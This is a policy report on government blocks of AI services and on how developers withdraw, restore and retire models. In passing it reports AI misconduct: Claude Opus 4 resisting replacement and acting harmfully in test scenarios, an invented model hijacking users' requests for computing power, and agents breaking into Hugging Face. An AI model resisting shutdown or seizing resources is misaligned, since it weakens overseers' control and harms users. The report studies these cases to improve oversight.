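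The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but that did not delete it from anyone's phone. The order to stop processing data depended on the companies obeying it, and they denied that the Garante had any authority over them. DeepSeek had also published its models' weights. An Italian who ran a copy on a private computer sent no data to China, so the order did not affect them, which is the right result for a privacy complaint. If the complaint had been about help with weapons, the same order would not have covered the most dangerous copies.

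Privacy law allowed the Garante to act but did not clearly compel it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives each national authority a list of corrective powers, from warnings to a ban on processing. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a German savings bank, that an authority that finds a breach need not use any of these powers if action is not necessary or proportionate to remedy it. The court had been stricter in 2020 about transfers of data outside the EU, ruling that an authority must stop a transfer if the data cannot be adequately protected and the company will not stop it. DeepSeek kept data in China, so that duty might eventually have arisen. But the Garante acted within two days of its first questions, long before it could have finished assessing whether the data was adequately protected. Both times the Garante acted, other European authorities were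 under the same law and began with questions or a joint task force instead.

### The blocks on Grok

In the first days of 2026, X users were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia followed a day later, and the Philippines did so within the week. The blocks restricted access from inside each country and didn't require xAI's cooperation, but users could get around them by routing their connection through another country.

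Malaysia's regulator gave the clearest warning of any authority discussed here, sending X and xAI notices on January 3 and January 8. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images after they were made. The regulator judged this inadequate because the harm came from the tool's design, and it promised to restore access once effective safeguards were in place. Indonesia's ministry summoned X to explain itself and relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online platforms to keep prohibited content off their services.

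The regulators could establish the facts without a laboratory because Grok had posted many of the images in public. They also did not have to ask how much Grok added to what other tools could do. Software for making such images already existed, but Grok made it available to a huge audience and published the results, and each image harmed the person in it whether or not another program could have made it. Anthropic's argument about weaker models would therefore have been a poor defence.

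xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on January 23, and the Philippines did so at about the same time. Indonesia waited until February 1, after X had sent a letter describing its new measures, and said that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed. It is hard to know how much the blocks achieved. Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations in the same week that xAI tightened its rules, and both could threaten a more valuable market.

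Governments could choose whether to block Grok. Britain, California and later the European Commission left it available while they investigated the same images. Indonesia's regulation placed the duty on the platform, and the ministry decided when to enforce it by cutting access.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Grok, Southeast Asia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
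| Power used | Export licensing | Limit on processing personal data | Limit on processing personal data | Control of online content |
| Trigger | Reported jailbreak; the letter cited military-intelligence use | Data leak and breaches of privacy law | Refusal to accept that EU law applied | Sexualised images of real people |
| Evidence | Amazon's report and an unpublished evaluation | Mostly open to public inspection | The companies' own reply | Images posted in public |
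| Notice | Hours | None to speak of | Two days | About a week in Malaysia |
| What the order covered | Foreigners everywhere | People in Italy | People in Italy | Users in the country |
| What happened | Worldwide shutdown | Block in Italy | App gone from Italian stores; weights unaffected | National blocks |
| Conditions for return | Negotiated in private | Published list with dates | None published with the order | Effective safeguards, as the regulator judged them |
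| Duty or choice | Choice | Choice | Choice | Choice |

All four powers came from laws that legislators wrote for other purposes, which helps explain the mismatches. The Garante could act on OpenAI's age checks but had no authority over dangerous abilities. Commerce could restrict foreigners' access, but it had no direct power over an unsafe product at home. If the Amazon jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, and the letter would have left the American's access lawful. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

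## Carrying out a withdrawal, restoring a model and retiring one

Anthropic took about four and a half hours to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. A developer may have less time when a jailbreak is spreading online, so it needs to establish in advance who decides, which model will replace the withdrawn one and whom to call first.

O'Brien and colleagues gave the first full account of this work in 2023. They adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, carry out the restriction, then recover and learn from the incident. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the idea in a wider set of security practices. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says existing incident response methods are not tailored to frontier AI, and calls for playbooks that state when to revoke access or roll back a model. *Evaluating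 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its policy on pausing. That developer was willing to remove a model from the market "as a last resort", but had not said what would trigger the removal or how it would carry it out.

### From the alarm to the order

Staff first confirm the finding, because an alarm can come from a real incident, a security test the company approved, or a mistake. Checking the list of approved tests takes a minute and can prevent an unnecessary outage.

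Staff can confirm a danger without knowing its cause. In a case invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. The engineers learn only after a full shutdown that the model had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

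Next, staff choose the narrowest measure that works. O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops the harm from spreading, from remediation, which fixes the cause. Banning an account takes minutes, while retraining a model can take weeks, so on the night itself staff are mostly choosing how to contain the harm. Engineers should test a new filter against variants of the jailbreak before they rely on it, and they should check any exemptions. In another of the paper's cases, a company considers keeping its trusted customers connected, then realises that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, and removes the model for everyone. Larkspur would have to consider whether attackers could break into its hospital's account too.

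Somebody then has to give the order. In the night-time case, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep at 5 a.m., so the leader of the security team consults the playbook and orders the shutdown without further authorisation. Larkspur's clause B had no provision allowing this. A sensible rule lets one person stop a model but requires two to restart it, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken restart.

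*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through an invented emergency. A live drill is better for measuring how long a withdrawal takes. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs works within 35 seconds, but the company needed about a day to roll back the GPT-4o update, and few developers will know where in that range their own withdrawal would fall until they try one. A drill may also show that the officer on call lacks permission to change what the servers run.

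An order to withdraw a model must reach every company that serves it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own retirement dates for Claude models. An emergency plan therefore needs, for each company, a contact who answers at night and a contract that obliges the company to comply.

### Fallback models and the threshold for acting

A fallback is whatever customers use while a model is unavailable, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one, especially where an outage could hurt somebody. They add that for some uses, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than depending on a fallback.

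Cloud companies already switch customers to another model when they retire one. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from its platform on March 31, 2026, it automatically moved standard customers to GPT-5.1, but customers with reserved capacity had to move themselves. Microsoft normally makes a replacement available for testing about 90 days before a retirement. Cloud companies could switch customers the same way in an emergency, but without time to test the replacement, a customer might find that its instructions no longer work.

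The developer also has to test the fallback for the fault that prompted the withdrawal. Larkspur could not roll back to L3, because the jailbreak worked on it too. Larkspur would have learned this sooner if it had routinely tried every new jailbreak on L3.

Customers can keep a fallback model on their own machines, where no developer controls it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, which they ran on their own machines. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recommended keeping a vetted model like this for work that hosted models reject. Such a copy would also remain available if a developer withdrew a hosted model, but nobody could withdraw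 the copy if it turned out to be dangerous.

A developer with a tested fallback can justify withdrawing a model on weaker evidence. Withdrawal is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds the cost of withdrawal divided by the harm of leaving a dangerous model up. In the earlier example of customers who could pay for a second model, that harm was $1 billion, and the fallback cut the cost of withdrawal from $60 million to $20 million, so the required probability falls from 6% to 2%.

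The threshold rises again when critical users depend on the model. If everyone has a fallback except a group of hospitals, and an outage would cause them another $40 million of harm, the threshold for a complete withdrawal returns to 6%, even if nearly all the danger comes from other users. Exempting the hospitals lowers it to just over 2% if their accounts carry 1% of the danger, because withdrawing the model from everyone else prevents $990 million of harm at a cost of $20 million. If attackers could take over the hospitals' accounts and still do half the harm, the threshold for this partial withdrawal would be 4%.

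These figures also show that developers have an incentive not to help customers prepare for a withdrawal, because they can then truthfully say that it would be too disruptive. The problem tends to get worse with time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn within days, before other products depended on them, and worry that companies will hesitate more over models that are deeply built into other software. A drafter can respond by requiring a tested fallback before launch, or by setting the withdrawal threshold as though customers had one.

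### Whom to tell and what to keep

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to group their customers before an incident so that they know whom to notify first. The developer contacts safety-critical customers directly, then businesses that have built products on the model. Individual subscribers may need only an email and a public notice. The notice should say what is unavailable, what to use instead and when the next update will come, without describing any jailbreak involved.

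The company should alert the authorities at the same time, without waiting to learn the cause. The deadlines in California and New York leave little time for a long investigation. Other developers may have the same weakness. Software companies handle this through coordinated disclosure, warning those affected privately before publishing the details.

Before engineers change anything, they should save the exact version of the model, its standing instructions and filters, the prompts and answers involved, and a timed record of who decided what. If the developer destroys the faulty model, nobody can use it to test a repair or study how the fault arose. Engineers should also stop routine deletion of logs, because first explanations often change. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in with tests it had run under reduced safeguards. Its August 26 investigation identified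 an internal research model as the main driver, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* favours a blameless review, on the grounds that the people closest to an incident will speak more honestly if they don't fear punishment. A regulator deciding on a fine still needs to know who did what, so the timed record should be kept separate from the review.

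### A rule for return

O'Brien and colleagues call for "an extremely high bar" before a company redeploys a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They left the requirements to later research, and many rules on withdrawal still don't cover redeployment.

A rule for restoring a model should state what the developer must fix, in testable terms. For a jailbreak, the condition suggested earlier for remedies would work, but the test needs enough attempts. If an attack fails in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If it fails in all of 500, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. The developer should also repeat its ordinary safety tests, because a repair can cause new faults.

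Before a developer restores a model, the remaining risk should be lower than the level that justified the withdrawal. In the earlier example, withdrawal caused a loss of 20, of which 15 came from the disruption of switching. Once customers have switched, that 15 cannot be recovered, and keeping the model offline adds a loss of only 5. Keeping it offline is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of the harm of 1,000 exceeds 0.5%, although it took a 2% chance to justify the withdrawal. A repair that reduces the chance from 3% to 1% is not enough to justify restoring the model. The argument is weaker for customers without a working fallback, because their losses grow every day.

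Somebody other than the engineers who made the repair should check it. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this works in medical trials. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson paused trials of their COVID-19 vaccines after participants fell ill. When this happens, an independent safety board investigates and can recommend restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then review the recommendation. The process can be cumbersome, as when AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. Two senior officers could approve an AI model's return after a minor fault, with an outside reviewer for any fault that might kill people. A slow restart also suits hosted models, since the developer can readmit a few vetted customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

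The rule also needs a default in case nobody decides. A suspension that a company imposed on itself should continue until somebody signs an approval for the model's return. Otherwise the company could bring back a faulty model just by waiting. It is fairer for a government order to lapse by default, because the company can't force the authority to decide. Commerce could have kept Fable 5 restricted indefinitely by doing nothing. An order that lapses after, say, 30 days unless the authority renews it with reasons would prevent that. The countdown should pause while the company owes the authority information, or the company could make the order lapse by answering slowly.

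Contracts can push a company to restore a model too early. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and Larkspur would use that up before it finished testing a filter. The emergency clauses in its contracts should therefore cover availability promises too. If the developer can't repair the fault, the rule should set a date on which the suspension becomes a retirement.

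### The retirement of GPT-4o

Developers may retire a model for almost any reason, but they seldom have to. They usually do it to save money. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to how many it serves. None of the laws or safety policies described so far requires a company to retire a model because it is old. In practice, a company's own promises are the main limit on its freedom to retire a model.

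When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Willison wrote on August 8 that losing a model without warning "could represent a sudden and unpleasant loss" for someone who relied on it for personal advice. After requests from paying customers, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. TechBriefly (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paid subscribers and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

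On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving subscribers 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people a day. If the percentage is based on everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among the paying customers who could still select it. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement, a users' campaign, accused OpenAI of breaking its promise.

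Other customers got more time. Businesses could keep using GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Programmers had about three months to stop using the chat version of the model. Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice was vague, and a specific notice period would have been far more useful to subscribers.

OpenAI presented all of this as a product decision, although it had acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A company can reasonably bring back a retired model because customers missed it. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o for safety reasons, the complaints would have been poor grounds for restoring it, and the attachment behind them might have been part of the danger. A company that announces a withdrawal should therefore say which kind it is.

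### Keeping retired models

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz said these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories, but he also wanted some form of continued access.

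Anthropic has kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users of its app and, on request, to programmers. It retired the model on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* contains no commitment to do the same for other models.

The company gives several reasons for these measures, including researchers' need to study old models and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. Another reason, which bears directly on withdrawal, is that Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced in fictional test scenarios, and sometimes behaved harmfully to avoid it when it had no other option. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones may only have adapted to it in an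 unhealthy way. What a model writes about its retirement is weak evidence of what it experiences, and Anthropic accepts that the setting can bias the answers. The harmful behaviour matters for safety whatever the model experiences. A developer should make sure it can shut a model down without that model's cooperation, including the cooperation of any monitoring software that runs on the model.

Keeping the weights also helps in an emergency, because a retired model can serve as a fallback. But loading it onto servers and testing it takes time, so Larkspur should not retire L3 until L4 has finished its probation.

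### When promised notice meets a safety withdrawal

| Company | Notice before retirement | Exception for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions, as little as two weeks for previews | Yes, for "safety or compliance concerns" |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None stated with the promise |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days for generally available models, 30 for previews | Yes, an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" |

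These promises were written for planned retirements, and documented procedures for emergencies are harder to find. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for procedures for limiting use, suspending a customer, retiring a version and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. It found that vendors offered them only in part, and much of its evidence consists of ordinary retirement schedules.

Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice before retiring a model could conflict with a safety withdrawal. If the company found a fault in a Claude model that no filter could contain and cut off access that evening, a customer could say it had broken its promise. Anthropic could reply that a suspension isn't a retirement, but that reply would become less convincing the longer the suspension lasted. Anthropic now lists Fable 5's retirement as no sooner than June 9, 2027, but that date would not have kept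 the model online during the suspension of June 2026.

OpenAI's exception settles which duty prevails, but customers can't easily tell when the company is relying on it. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that the remaining general versions of GPT-4o would leave its API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI promises six on the same page for generally available models. The company cited no safety or compliance concern, and a customer complained on its community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also said the company would give "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety forced an earlier date, but the current version omits that sentence.

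Larkspur could avoid both problems with a clause like this:

> The notice periods in this policy do not apply when the company suspends or withdraws a model under its safety policy. The company must then give as much notice as the danger allows and publish its reason within 24 hours. If the company has not restored the model after 90 days, it must retire the model or publish a date for its decision. Before the company uses this exception to retire a model, the Chief Safety Officer must send the board a written finding of danger.

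The written finding makes it harder to pass off a cost-saving retirement as a safety measure. Customers should also get the same refund after a safety withdrawal as after an ordinary retirement at short notice. If they got less, Larkspur would have a reason to invent dangers, and if they got more, it would have a reason to overlook real ones.
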